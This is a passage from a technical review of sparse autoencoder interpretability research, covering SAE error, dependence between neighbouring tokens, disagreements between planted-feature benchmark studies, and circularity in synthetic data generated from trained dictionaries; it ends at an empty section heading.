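An SAE trained on a narrower range of text should have fewer features to learn, and so should leave less linear error. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical text and compared them with general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma models. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percentage points more variance, and their remaining error was less linearly predictable. This supports the explanation that missing features cause the linear error, although an SAE would probably do better on text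 similar to its training data whatever the error contained.

### Does the model react unusually to SAE error?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 Small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. This suggests that SAE errors affect the model more than leftover noise would.

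Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed Gurnee's result but found that it was largely due to how the random errors were chosen. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore tried two comparisons that were more realistic: the difference between two random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations, and the difference between two real activations. Errors in these directions generally changed the model's output by amounts closer to those for SAE errors, and nearly matched them at layer 6.

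Engels and colleagues say that the effect disappears after this correction. Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious, because the remaining gap varied considerably between layers. Their result still shows that noise spread evenly over all directions is a poor substitute for SAE error. Noise with the covariance of real activations would be better, but it would not reproduce the predictable length that Engels and colleagues found.

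### A straight line and a parabola

Engels and colleagues used two synthetic checks to test their interpretation of the error. They assumed that SAE error has three sources: features missing from the dictionary, a dense part of the activation that no sparse dictionary can capture, and mistakes the SAE introduces. They expected the linear map to recover most of the first two and miss the third. If so, the SAE and the linear map together should explain the same amount of variance regardless of how many features are missing.

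For the first check, they needed activations with known features. They took the output of a Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 16,000 latents, which is a sparse sum of known directions by construction, and treated it as the activation. They then passed it through the SAE again and changed one source of error at a time:

1. To simulate missing features, they masked some of the SAE's latents.
2. To simulate a dense part, they added Gaussian noise to the activation.
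3. To simulate mistakes, they added Gaussian noise to the SAE's new output.

The line was horizontal, as expected. The estimated dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activation and 0.10 with the noise added to the output. The estimated mistakes had a correlation of 0.14 with the activation noise and 0.90 with the output noise. The method therefore separated the sources on these data, though not perfectly.

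The second check used sums of random vectors and failed. Engels and colleagues generated 100,000 random Gaussian vectors in 4,000 dimensions, with power-law frequencies and about 100 active per sample. They masked some vectors to simulate a dictionary with missing features. Even with no added noise, the explained variance followed a parabola that was lowest when about half the features were missing.

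They suggest that random vectors lack the structure of SAE latents. A short calculation shows what kind of structure matters. Let f be the share of the variance that comes from the masked features. Suppose that masked and unmasked features fire independently and that each group spreads its variance evenly over all directions. The best linear guess at the masked part is then f times the activation, which leaves f(1 − f) of the total variance unexplained. The SAE and the linear map together explain

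1 − f(1 − f),

which is a parabola with its minimum at f = 0.5.

| Share of variance from masked features | Explained by the SAE alone | SAE plus linear map, random directions | SAE plus linear map, separate subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% | 100% |
| 25% | 75% | 81% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 81% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

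In the last column, the masked features lie in directions that the other features don't use, so a linear map can separate the two groups completely. With 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, nearly every direction contains some of both groups. The success of the first check suggests that SAE latents are closer to the last column. The first check also kept the real firing patterns, which may have helped, because a linear map can predict a masked feature partly from the features that fire with it.

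A generator with random directions can therefore give misleading results about SAE error. In the second check, the simulated SAE made no mistakes and the data contained no noise, yet by this calculation up to a quarter of the variance would count as nonlinear error. The same overlap could contribute to nonlinear error in real models. It is unlikely to explain all of the error in the middle layers, because error caused by overlap should shrink once the missing features account for less than half of the variance, and nonlinear error in those layers stayed constant as the dictionary grew. It fell somewhat in the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined.

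Engels and colleagues support their explanation by citing *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, in which Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested how the model reacts to synthetic vectors. They moved real layer-1 activations in small steps towards different targets and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest. On average, this was step 41 when the targets were real activations and step 52 when they were Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. Targets made by swapping an activation's latents for others that fire about as often averaged 50, but the average fell to 43 when the replacements also matched the original cosine similarities. Part of this improvement came from distance, because the less structured vectors lay further from the starting point.

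Both kinds of synthetic vector in this experiment used directions from a trained SAE, so it did not test random feature directions. It shows that even directions learned from the model can produce unrealistic activations if a generator combines them without regard to their geometry.

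## Dependence between neighbouring tokens

Text usually keeps the same language, topic and speaker for tens or hundreds of tokens, so a model's features for these properties should stay active over long stretches. Planted-feature generators rarely reproduce this persistence. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw new random numbers for every sample, and Korznikov and colleagues also build each sample separately. Marks and colleagues sort features into topic-like groups, but they pick a new group for each sample, as if every token came from a different document.

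### A switch with memory

The smallest sequential generator gives each feature a two-state Markov chain. A feature that is on stays on at the next token with probability a, and a feature that is off turns on with probability b. In the long run, features turn off as often as they turn on, so the firing probability p satisfies

p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b.

For p = 0.01 and a = 0.9, b is 0.01 × 0.1/0.99, or about 0.001. Each episode of firing ends with probability 0.1 per token, so it lasts 1/0.1 = 10 tokens on average. A million tokens contain 10,000 firings, but the number of separate episodes is only about

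1,000,000 × p × (1 − a) = 1,000.

Independent draws with the same firing probability would give about 9,900 episodes, nearly all of them one token long. The chain's memory also raises the standard deviation of the number of firings from about 100 to about 430.

The table shows how this would affect the rarest features of three generators if the generators had memory. It assumes 200 million samples for each of the first two and, for the third, the million distinct samples that Choi and colleagues used.

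| Rarest feature in | Firings | Episodes if a = 0.9 | Episodes if a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench-16k | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Korznikov and colleagues' log-uniform setting | 630 | 63 | 6 |
| Choi and colleagues' largest setting, exponent 1 | 490 | 49 | 5 |

How much harm this does depends on whether the other features also persist during an episode. Ten tokens from an episode are nearly copies of one another if they do, but if all the other features change at every token, the feature appears with ten different sets of other features.

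A feature's direction is harder to estimate when the feature appears against fewer different backgrounds. Suppose someone knew when a feature fired and estimated its direction by averaging those samples and subtracting the overall mean. If the feature had strength 4.5 and the background had a total variance of 784, as in SynthSAEBench, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true direction would be roughly 0.97 with 630 different backgrounds and about 0.79 with 63. An SAE can do better than averaging because it can account for the other features, but it also has to separate the feature from whatever accompanies it.

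### The independence assumption in the loss

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that SAEs are badly suited to language because they assume that tokens are independent. Their proposition treats SAE training as Bayesian inference, with the reconstruction error as a negative log-likelihood and the sparsity penalty as a negative log-prior. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior is a product:

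P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λS(z₁)) × … × exp(−λS(z_T))

Under such a prior, the latents at one token are independent of those at every other token and have the same distribution. The proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, though in the last two a hard limit on active latents replaces the penalty. As a corollary, the number of active latents has the same distribution at every position. This is clearest in TopK, which uses k latents at every token.

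However, this prior describes the loss, and an SAE can work well on data that violate it. The average loss over a set of tokens is the same in any order, so with unlimited data the best dictionary depends only on the pooled distribution of single activations. Two generators that produce the same single samples, one with memory and one without, have the same best SAE. (BatchTopK is a slight exception, because its cut-off depends on the other tokens in the batch. This matters little when batches are large and well shuffled.)

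Dependence between neighbouring tokens affects an ordinary SAE indirectly, in two ways. It reduces the effective sample size, and shuffling doesn't fix this because it spreads an episode over many batches without creating new episodes. It also affects the pooled distribution, because a persistent topic feature fires on the same tokens as many word features, and tokens late in a text may have more active features than early ones. A generator can imitate these two patterns in the pooled distribution with independent samples if it first draws a topic and a position for each sample.

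Methods that use context can also gain information that the pooled distribution does not contain. An example is the pair of perpendicular Gaussian signals with equal variance, whose directions no method can recover from independent samples. Suppose that the first signal has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens and the second a correlation of 0.1. A direction at angle θ from the first carries a mixture with a correlation of

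0.9·cos²θ + 0.1·sin²θ,

which is highest at θ = 0. The slowest-changing direction is therefore the first planted one. If both signals changed at the same rate, the ambiguity would remain.

### How long signals last in real activations

Lubana and colleagues found that, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between a token's activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier depended on the token's position in the text. When they projected each activation onto the space spanned by earlier activations in the same text, 500 tokens of context explained up to 80% of the variance. Part of this is automatic, since 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and more if the activations were concentrated in a few directions.

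A third measure, effective dimension, is relevant to the corollary about constant sparsity. At each position, Lubana and colleagues calculated it as the inverse of the average squared cosine similarity between activations from different texts. It rose steadily through the text but stayed almost constant when they shuffled the tokens within each text. They interpret the rise to mean that activations later in a text take more concepts to explain.

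The result is good evidence that the distribution of activations changes with position, but it does not show whether L0 should change too. Suppose exactly one feature is active on every token, chosen from 100 perpendicular features early in a text and from 1,000 later. The effective dimension then rises from 100 to 1,000 while L0 stays at 1.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) looked at single latents instead. After a latent fires, the activation's projection onto that latent's decoder direction is higher than usual. The paper measured how much of this increase remains τ tokens later, using SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Its control text joined sentences from different documents, which preserves continuity within each sentence but removes it across the document.

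Median persistence fell much more slowly in natural documents than in the control. Luo and colleagues fitted power laws with an exponent of about 0.32 for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for the control. By these fits, making the lag 100 times longer leaves about 23% of the persistence in natural text and less than 2% in the control. In natural documents, median persistence was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest lag they tested. Persistence here measures the signal along a direction, not repeated firing, so other features with overlapping directions may contribute.

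The simple Markov chain does not fit these figures well. With the settings used above, its persistence after τ tokens is about 0.9^τ, which is 3% after 32 tokens and close to zero after 100. Giving each feature its own a would not help, because the median of such exponential curves is itself exponential. If the power law is a fair description, a typical feature needs more than one timescale. A generator could add a slowly changing variable for the document's topic that makes related features more likely to turn on again.

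Luo and colleagues also tested whether past latents help reconstruct the present activation. To the reconstruction, they added a fixed multiple of each latent's earlier activation along that latent's decoder direction. With a BatchTopK SAE on Pythia, this removed 0.89% of the reconstruction error at a lag of one token and 0.22% at 32 tokens. On Gemma, it removed about 0.40% at one token and 0.02% at 16. Activations from the shuffled documents gave no improvement.

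The gains are real but very small. A likely reason is that the language model has already copied the relevant context into the current activation, where an ordinary SAE can read it.

### Three methods that use token order

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer computes the predictable part from earlier tokens, using the current activation to select among them. An ordinary sparse encoder encodes the novel part. Only the novel part is assumed to be independent over time.

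On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance, the same as BatchTopK. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length, but on its own it explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel part. One would expect this if the predictable part changes slowly.

One of their experiments has a known answer in the text, though not in the activations. They placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model the words visited on a random walk over it, so only the order of the words revealed the layout. The predictable part reproduced the grid clearly, while ordinary SAE latents did so only partly. For four of the nine words, substituting another word's predictable code changed the model's next-word predictions as the grid implied.

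In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) encode each token independently and use token order only in training. They assume that text comes from variables that change slowly across the text, such as meaning, and variables that change quickly, such as grammar. A fifth of the latents must reconstruct the model's activation on their own, as in a Matryoshka SAE. An extra loss trains these latents to activate similarly on adjacent tokens and differently on tokens elsewhere in the batch.

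Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs by comparing each token with the previous one. Explained variance was within about one percentage point of ordinary SAEs, and the latents were better at predicting the subject of an exam question. When the researchers compared each token with a random recent token instead, probes that identify which question a token came from improved by 0.11, but probes for parts of speech got worse by 0.10.

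Luo and colleagues object that this method fixes in advance which latents are slow. Their Persistent SAE learns a coefficient λⱼ for each latent and reconstructs the activation from a running average:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t)

Here aⱼ(t) is the latent's ordinary sparse activation at token t. Explained variance was 0.93 on Pythia and 0.73 on Gemma, compared with 0.94 and 0.73 for BatchTopK. The running averages had 400 to 500 nonzero entries per token, while the other SAEs had roughly 20 active latents. When the decoder could use only the 20 largest entries, reconstruction was still within the range of the ordinary SAEs.

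Most latents were fast. The slow ones tended to follow broad subjects, and their learned coefficients agreed with the measured persistence. Even so, the averages decay quickly. The highest coefficient among Luo and colleagues' published examples is 0.70 for Pythia and 0.92 for Gemma, so a contribution halves every two tokens in Pythia and every eight in Gemma. Signals that last for hundreds of tokens must therefore come mainly from latents that keep firing.

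Persistent SAEs and Temporal SAEs both impose smoothness, so their smoothness scores are weak evidence that they have found slow features. On Pythia, the slowest 1% of Persistent SAE latents scored 0.21 before averaging and 0.05 after it (lower is smoother), compared with 0.15 for ordinary SAEs. The two papers also disagree about which Temporal SAE latents are smoother on Pythia. Bhalla and colleagues report 0.09 for the supposedly slow latents and 0.17 for the others, while Luo and colleagues got 0.18 and 0.11 in their own training runs. On Gemma, both teams found 0.10 and 0.15.

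### Few planted tests have sequences

Planted features with known timescales would be a better test, but in very few planted tests do samples depend on each other at all. An older example, *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021), comes from research on recovering hidden variables that have passed through a nonlinear function. It planted ten variables whose average values depended on the previous time step or on an outside action, then used a random neural network to turn them into 20 observed numbers. These variables are continuous, so they do not switch on and off like the features in SAE tests.

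Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, come closer to the SAE setting. Their generator is

x_t = Az_t, with z_t = B₁z_{t−1} + … + B_Lz_{t−L} + Mz_t + ε_t.

The matrices B₁ to B_L describe how earlier features influence the present ones, M describes influences within a single token, and ε_t is new random input. Song, Sun and colleagues prove that the covariances between activations at different lags, together with non-Gaussian input, determine the model up to a known family of transformations. With further restrictions on M, these properties determine each feature up to order and scale. The researchers report that their method works on synthetic data built to satisfy these conditions.

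Those conditions leave out much of what makes real activations difficult. The theorem requires at least as many dimensions as features, which rules out superposition. The features are also weighted sums of past values and fresh noise, so they are almost never exactly zero.

Song, Sun and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-160M and found plausible links, such as one from nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81. But the features are numbered past 2,600 and the model has 768 dimensions, so the theorem does not cover this case.

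SynthSAEBench could provide a more demanding test with a small change to its Gaussian copula. Instead of drawing a new vector g of normally distributed numbers for every sample, it could use

g_t = r·g_{t−1} + √(1 − r²)·(new draw),

with r between 0 and 1. This gives the switches memory without changing how often features fire or which ones fire together. An ordinary SAE trained on shuffled samples should then do worse only because it has seen fewer separate episodes. Giving two unrelated groups of features different values of r would also show whether a Persistent SAE assigns higher coefficients to the features that really last longer.

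## Why planted-feature studies disagree

Two teams tested SAEs on SynthSAEBench and ranked the same architectures differently. Matryoshka SAEs came first in one study and last in the other. Across planted-feature studies, recovery ranges from almost perfect to almost none. Differences in the planted data explain part of this spread, but the studies also differ in the number of latents, the training and the scoring.

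### The benchmark's own results

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures on SynthSAEBench-16k: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. Every SAE had a quarter as many latents (4,096) as there were planted features, and was trained on 200 million samples. They varied the SAEs' L0 from 15 to 45 (the true value was 34) and trained five SAEs from different random starts at each level.

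Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with the highest matched cosine and an F1 of up to about 0.88, although their reconstructions were poor. Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance but recovered the features badly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly on every measure. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision, so no setting gave a near-perfect detector.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained supervised linear classifiers, or probes, for the 4,096 most common features, and these did much better, with an average F1 of 0.974 (precision 0.980, recall 0.968). A probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. A JumpReLU latent does the same, so with the right encoder weights it could have detected these features as well as the probes did, but training did not produce those weights.

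Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in the SAEs and their training, not in the linear representation hypothesis, because the hypothesis holds by construction in their data. This is a fair conclusion about the benchmark, but it is less informative about language models. The experiment shows that SAEs would struggle even if the hypothesis were true, but it includes no data that departs from the hypothesis, so it cannot show whether such departures cause further trouble in real activations.

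### How much the narrow dictionary matters

An SAE with 4,096 latents cannot give each of 16,384 features its own latent, so the poor results might only reflect a shortage of latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately used fewer latents than features, which is probably also the situation in SAEs for language models. They regard the resulting mixing of features as the problem that a better SAE should solve.

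The matched cosine does not penalise a narrow dictionary, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses the 4,096 most common planted directions as its perfect control. Training harms a narrow dictionary because it rewards hedging.

The blog post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, by one of the benchmark's creators, separates the effects of width and training. An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly modified the SAE and its training to raise its scores, while keeping the width at 4,096. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the probes, and the matched cosine rose from 0.78 to 0.84. A separate test used the true coefficients and trained only a decoder with 4,096 latents, which reached a matched cosine of about 0.87.

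The SAE could therefore detect features accurately with a narrow dictionary, but the dictionary's width limited how well it learned their directions. The original matched cosine was 0.22 below 1. The agent's changes closed 0.06 of this gap, and perfect coefficients would close another 0.03. The remaining 0.13 comes from fitting a narrow dictionary by squared error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim about the bottleneck is therefore right for detection, but it is right for directions only if the number of latents counts as part of the SAE's design.

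The agent's most unusual change was to correct the encoder's first guess. After the usual encoding, the SAE computes what its reconstruction has missed, encodes that remainder, and adds 30% of the result to the latents' original scores:

h ← h + 0.3·E(x − q − Wz)

It then selects the active latents again. Using more than three of these corrections raised explained variance but made recovery worse. Matching Pursuit similarly reconstructs crowded data better without finding the features. The post lists other changes that helped, such as starting with a high L0 and lowering it during training, and sorting Matryoshka latents by how often they fire.

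A reader of the post reported that another group of Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989. Their method switches off about a third of the active latents, those that contribute little to the reconstruction. These scores show what is possible on this benchmark, but the post's author suspects that the agent tuned its SAE too closely to one generator. The correction step with a weight of 0.3 seemed to break SAEs on real language models.

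Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, removed the shortage of latents altogether by training dictionaries with 16,384. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It assigns each latent a probability of being active and revises these probabilities several times, so that a latent becomes less likely once an overlapping one has accounted for the same evidence. BeFOND beat every baseline on matched cosine, F1, and F1 for the rarest quarter of the features. The methods thus still differed when there were enough latents for every feature. (Vafaii and colleagues turned off the scaling of child features by their parents, so their scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.)

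### The same benchmark with a different winner

Korznikov and colleagues also ran four architectures on SynthSAEBench. They set the SAE's L0 to k and reported the mean nearest cosine instead of the matched cosine.

| Architecture | Explained variance, k = 20 | Nearest cosine, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Nearest cosine, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
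| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The results conflict on Matryoshka, which beat JumpReLU and BatchTopK in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's original study but did worse than both here. It trails BatchTopK by a tiny amount at k = 20 but by 0.11 at k = 100. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly equal in the original study but differ here by 0.12 at k = 20. TopK's lead here does not contradict the original study, which did not test plain TopK.

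### Too few latents for the reported scores

Korznikov and colleagues do not report how many latents these SAEs had. They say they reused the hyperparameters from their own synthetic test, in which the SAEs had 3,200 latents. But a dictionary that small could not have produced TopK's scores if the average covers all 16,384 features.

To see why, suppose that m perpendicular features share the same nearest latent. The best direction for that latent is midway between them, which gives a cosine similarity of 1/√m with each. The average over all features is highest when every latent serves the same number of features, so

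mean nearest cosine ≤ √(number of latents / number of features).

The limit is 0.44 for 3,200 latents and 0.50 for 4,096. These values are slightly too low because the planted directions are not exactly perpendicular. But even if every pair of features had a cosine similarity of 0.2, roughly that of the closest pair in the benchmark, the limits would rise only to 0.60 and 0.63. TopK scored higher, at 0.644 and 0.825. An average of 0.825 would need at least about 10,000 latents.

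Korznikov and colleagues may therefore have used 16,384 latents, one per planted feature, as they did with their own generator. They may instead have averaged over only some of the features, or over latents. If they used 16,384 latents, their SAEs had four times as many as those in the original study, and the two studies tested quite different problems.

The choice of measure could also account for much of the difference. A dictionary of the 4,096 most common planted directions has a matched cosine of 1 but a mean nearest cosine over all features of only about 0.35, because the other 12,288 features have a cosine of about 0.13 with their closest latent. By the same calculation, an SAE with a matched cosine of 0.78 would have a mean nearest cosine of about 0.3, close to the 0.309 that Korznikov and colleagues report for Matryoshka. Their low score could therefore in principle come from a similar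 SAE.

Each team scored all its SAEs in the same way, so a different measure would not by itself explain why the ranking changed. It could if the architectures learn different kinds of features. Matryoshka training favours broad and common features, which may raise an SAE's score when only the best 4,096 matches count and lower it when every rare feature counts. Nobody has checked this by scoring the same SAEs in both ways.

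### Sparsity and training settings

The choice of k strongly affects the scores but does not explain the reversal. With about 34 features of similar strength active per sample, 20 correct directions could reconstruct only about 60% of the variance. TopK explained 90% at k = 20, so many of its latents must have combined several features, which the benchmark's trees make easy. At k = 100 there was much less need to combine features, and every architecture recovered individual features better. But Matryoshka was last at both settings.

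The studies may also disagree because of the auxiliary loss, which revives dead latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs improved when they computed this loss separately for each nested group of latents, especially at low L0. Korznikov and colleagues may have used the standard version, which would have put Matryoshka at a disadvantage. That disadvantage should have been largest at k = 20, but Matryoshka fell further behind BatchTopK at k = 100.

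TopK's large lead may also depend on how the researchers trained the other SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues attribute a similar lead on their own data to TopK's fixed number of active latents. Vafaii and colleagues point out that whether a TopK latent fires depends on the scores of all the others, while whether a trained JumpReLU or BatchTopK latent fires depends only on its own weighted sum and a fixed threshold. When features overlap, that sum and threshold in general cannot give the exact probability that a feature is active.

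If either explanation is right, TopK should beat BatchTopK fairly consistently. But in the 16 settings Choi and colleagues tested, the two methods' matched cosines never differ by more than about 0.11. On SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues found gaps of more than 0.3 in nearest cosine. The way they trained BatchTopK, such as the learning rate or auxiliary loss they used, could explain the larger gaps, but the two studies also used different data and measures.

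Korznikov and colleagues themselves doubt that TopK's advantage carries over to language models. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard evaluations. These scores are weak evidence about recovery, because their paper's main argument is that such evaluations cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features.

Results from real models give modest support to the original ranking of Matryoshka. In *SAEBench*, a set of evaluations for language-model SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on the usual proxy measures but much better on measures of how well an SAE separates concepts. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that two of these separation measures can get worse as an SAE trains, so they are poor guides to quality. Choi and colleagues saw no advantage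 for Matryoshka when they used single latents to classify text. It scored 0.72 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on GPT-2 Small, while BatchTopK scored 0.73 and 0.75.

### Good and poor recovery in other studies

Choi and colleagues suggest that differences in the data explain why some earlier studies found good recovery and others did not. They cite the test by Song and colleagues, which has only 16 features, as an example of good recovery, and the study by Barin-Pacela and colleagues as an example of poor recovery.

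Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested which part of an SAE fails. As an ideal case, they used the FISTA search to find each sample's coefficients with the true dictionary. They compared this with ordinary SAEs, with FISTA applied to an SAE's frozen dictionary, and with FISTA starting from the SAE's own coefficients. They also tested every method on combinations of features that never occurred together in training. FISTA did not close the gap to the ideal case when it used an SAE's dictionary, which suggests that the learned directions are the main problem.

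In Choi and colleagues' own sweep, TopK went from near-perfect recovery to almost none as the number of equally common features grew, so the data can produce both outcomes. A better search for coefficients helped only when the directions were nearly right, which helps reconcile different views on whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault.

However, the earlier studies also used different measures. Song and colleagues report the matched cosine, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues report the coefficient correlation, which is often much lower for the same SAE. For TopK with 6,144 equally common features, Choi and colleagues found a matched cosine of 0.81 and a coefficient correlation of 0.61. The choice of measure could therefore explain part of the contrast between good and poor recovery.

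The two groups also disagree about whether searching for coefficients throughout training solves the problem. Choi and colleagues report that ConSDL, which does this, worked in all their synthetic settings, whereas Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a similar method got worse with larger dictionaries. ConSDL's refitting step may matter a great deal here. On Pythia-160M activations, the method without refitting left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead, and dictionaries trained from different random starts had a matched cosine of only 0.29. Refitting removed all the dead latents and raised the matched cosine to 0.84. On the image model CLIP, the method without refitting had no dead latents, and adding the step barely changed the matched cosine, so the importance of refitting depends on the data.

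*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) also reports a negative result on sparse sums of planted directions with non-negative strengths. It describes the failure as SAEs recovering less in practice than is recoverable in principle.

### The studies side by side

The table shows how many settings differ between studies. Latents per feature is the SAE's width divided by the number of planted features.

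| Study | Planted features and dimensions | Latents per feature | Active features (SAE's L0) | Training samples | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 16 in 8 | — | 3 | — | matched cosine | good recovery |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | several sizes | — | varied | — | coefficient correlation | poor recovery by SAEs |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 in 768 | 0.25 | 34 (15 to 45) | 200 million | matched cosine | Matryoshka best, at 0.78 |
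| Vafaii and colleagues | 16,384 in 768 | 1 | about 34 | 200 million | matched cosine | BeFOND best |
| Korznikov and colleagues, on SynthSAEBench | 16,384 in 768 | not reported | 34 (20 or 100) | not reported | mean nearest cosine | TopK 0.64 and 0.83; Matryoshka 0.31 and 0.38 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, own generator | 3,200 in 100 | 1 | 20 (20) | not reported | share of features with nearest cosine above 0.8 | TopK 43% to 99.9%; others at most 9% |
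| Choi and colleagues | 3,072 to 12,288 in 768 | 1 | 49 to 60 (60 to 120 for TopK) | 1 million, used five times | matched cosine | TopK 0.18 to 0.98; ConSDL 0.92 to 1.00 |

Controlled experiments have isolated the effects of some of these settings. Choi and colleagues changed the feature frequencies while keeping the number of features fixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso separately changed the number of dimensions, the SAE's L0 and the Matryoshka auxiliary loss. Peng and colleagues varied the number of latents on the same kind of planted data. Each change affected recovery, so any of them could contribute to disagreement between studies.

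The effect of dictionary size in Choi and colleagues' sweep is harder to interpret, because they kept the number of samples fixed. Counting repeated passes, each feature fires about 98,000 times in training with 3,072 features, but about 24,000 times with 12,288. In SynthSAEBench, the average is about 415,000. ConSDL's success shows that about 24,000 firings are enough for one method, but TopK might still improve with longer training, which Choi and colleagues did not test separately.

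No published experiment has isolated the cause of Matryoshka's reversed rank on SynthSAEBench. The number of latents is a strong candidate, because the bound on the nearest cosine shows that either the width or the averaging must differ from the original study's. Differences in training settings could also explain the reversal, particularly for BatchTopK. To separate these explanations, someone could train TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with both teams' settings, at 4,096 and 16,384 latents, and score them all with both measures. The narrower SAEs take only 15 to 20 minutes each to train on one H100 GPU.

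## Setting the generator from trained dictionaries, and the circularity in it

A trained SAE seems to supply every number a generator needs. After running it on a few million tokens, an experimenter can measure how often each latent fires, how strongly, and with which others, and the decoder gives each latent a direction. Data generated from these measurements should look more like a language model's activations than sums of random vectors do. But the experimenter would then be testing SAEs on data modelled on an SAE's output, including its mistakes.

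### Borrowing only the directions

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, followed part of this recipe. They planted 70 nearly perpendicular decoder directions from Gemma Scope and switched each on independently with probability 0.2, so about 14 were active at once. They then tested whether the latents active when two features occur together are all those that respond to either feature alone. This was nearly true for sufficiently wide SAEs.

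On real text, Bolik and colleagues found that some latents that fired on a bare noun stopped firing when up to five adjectives were put in front of it, as in "yellow shovel". They conclude that SAE latents do not simply add together outside idealised settings.

The contrast doesn't show why, because the generator left out hierarchy, correlated firing and rare features all at once. Absorption alone could switch off a noun's latent when a more specific latent fires instead.

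Taking the directions from Gemma also added very little realism. If an experimenter rotates all the planted directions together, the dictionary that an SAE should learn rotates with them. Recovery therefore depends on how similar the directions are to one another, and 70 nearly perpendicular directions from Gemma are much like 70 nearly perpendicular random ones. To gain more realism from a trained SAE, an experimenter would also have to borrow its latents' firing patterns and their similarities to one another.

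### How the test becomes circular

An SAE's statistics depend partly on its training setup. The average firing rate of its latents is L0 divided by the number of latents. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with L0 between 80 and 320, so the average rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.43% on the same activations. The loss also matters, since a penalty on frequent firing can remove most dense latents. The random initialization matters as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained from different initializations share only about 30% of their features.

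Using these statistics also makes an SAE's errors part of the ground truth. In the earlier example of absorption, "dog" fires only with "animal", and the SAE learns one latent for animals other than dogs and another for "animal plus dog". If an experimenter plants those two latents as the true features and never lets them fire together, the samples are the same as before, but the features counted as correct are different.

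| | Original features | Features copied from the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | "animal", on 25% of samples | "animal", on 20% of samples |
| Second feature | "dog", always with the first | "animal plus dog", never with the first |
| Resulting samples | 20% animal, 5% animal plus dog | 20% animal, 5% animal plus dog |
| Matched cosine of an SAE with full absorption | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Recall of its animal latent | 80% | 100% |

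A new SAE that makes the same mistake now gets a perfect score. Success on such data shows that SAEs can recover the kind of features SAEs produce, but not that they recover a model's features.

The copied data also lack whatever the first SAE failed to reconstruct, which was about 15% of the variance in Korznikov and colleagues' best SAEs for that layer. The choice of data can change a result. Engels and colleagues' synthetic checks of SAE error worked on SAE outputs but not on sums of random vectors.

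Failure is still informative, because a method that can't recover an SAE's latents from clean sums of them has a serious problem. Comparisons between architectures are less reliable, since data generated from a BatchTopK SAE may favour BatchTopK.

### Why good quality scores do not solve the problem

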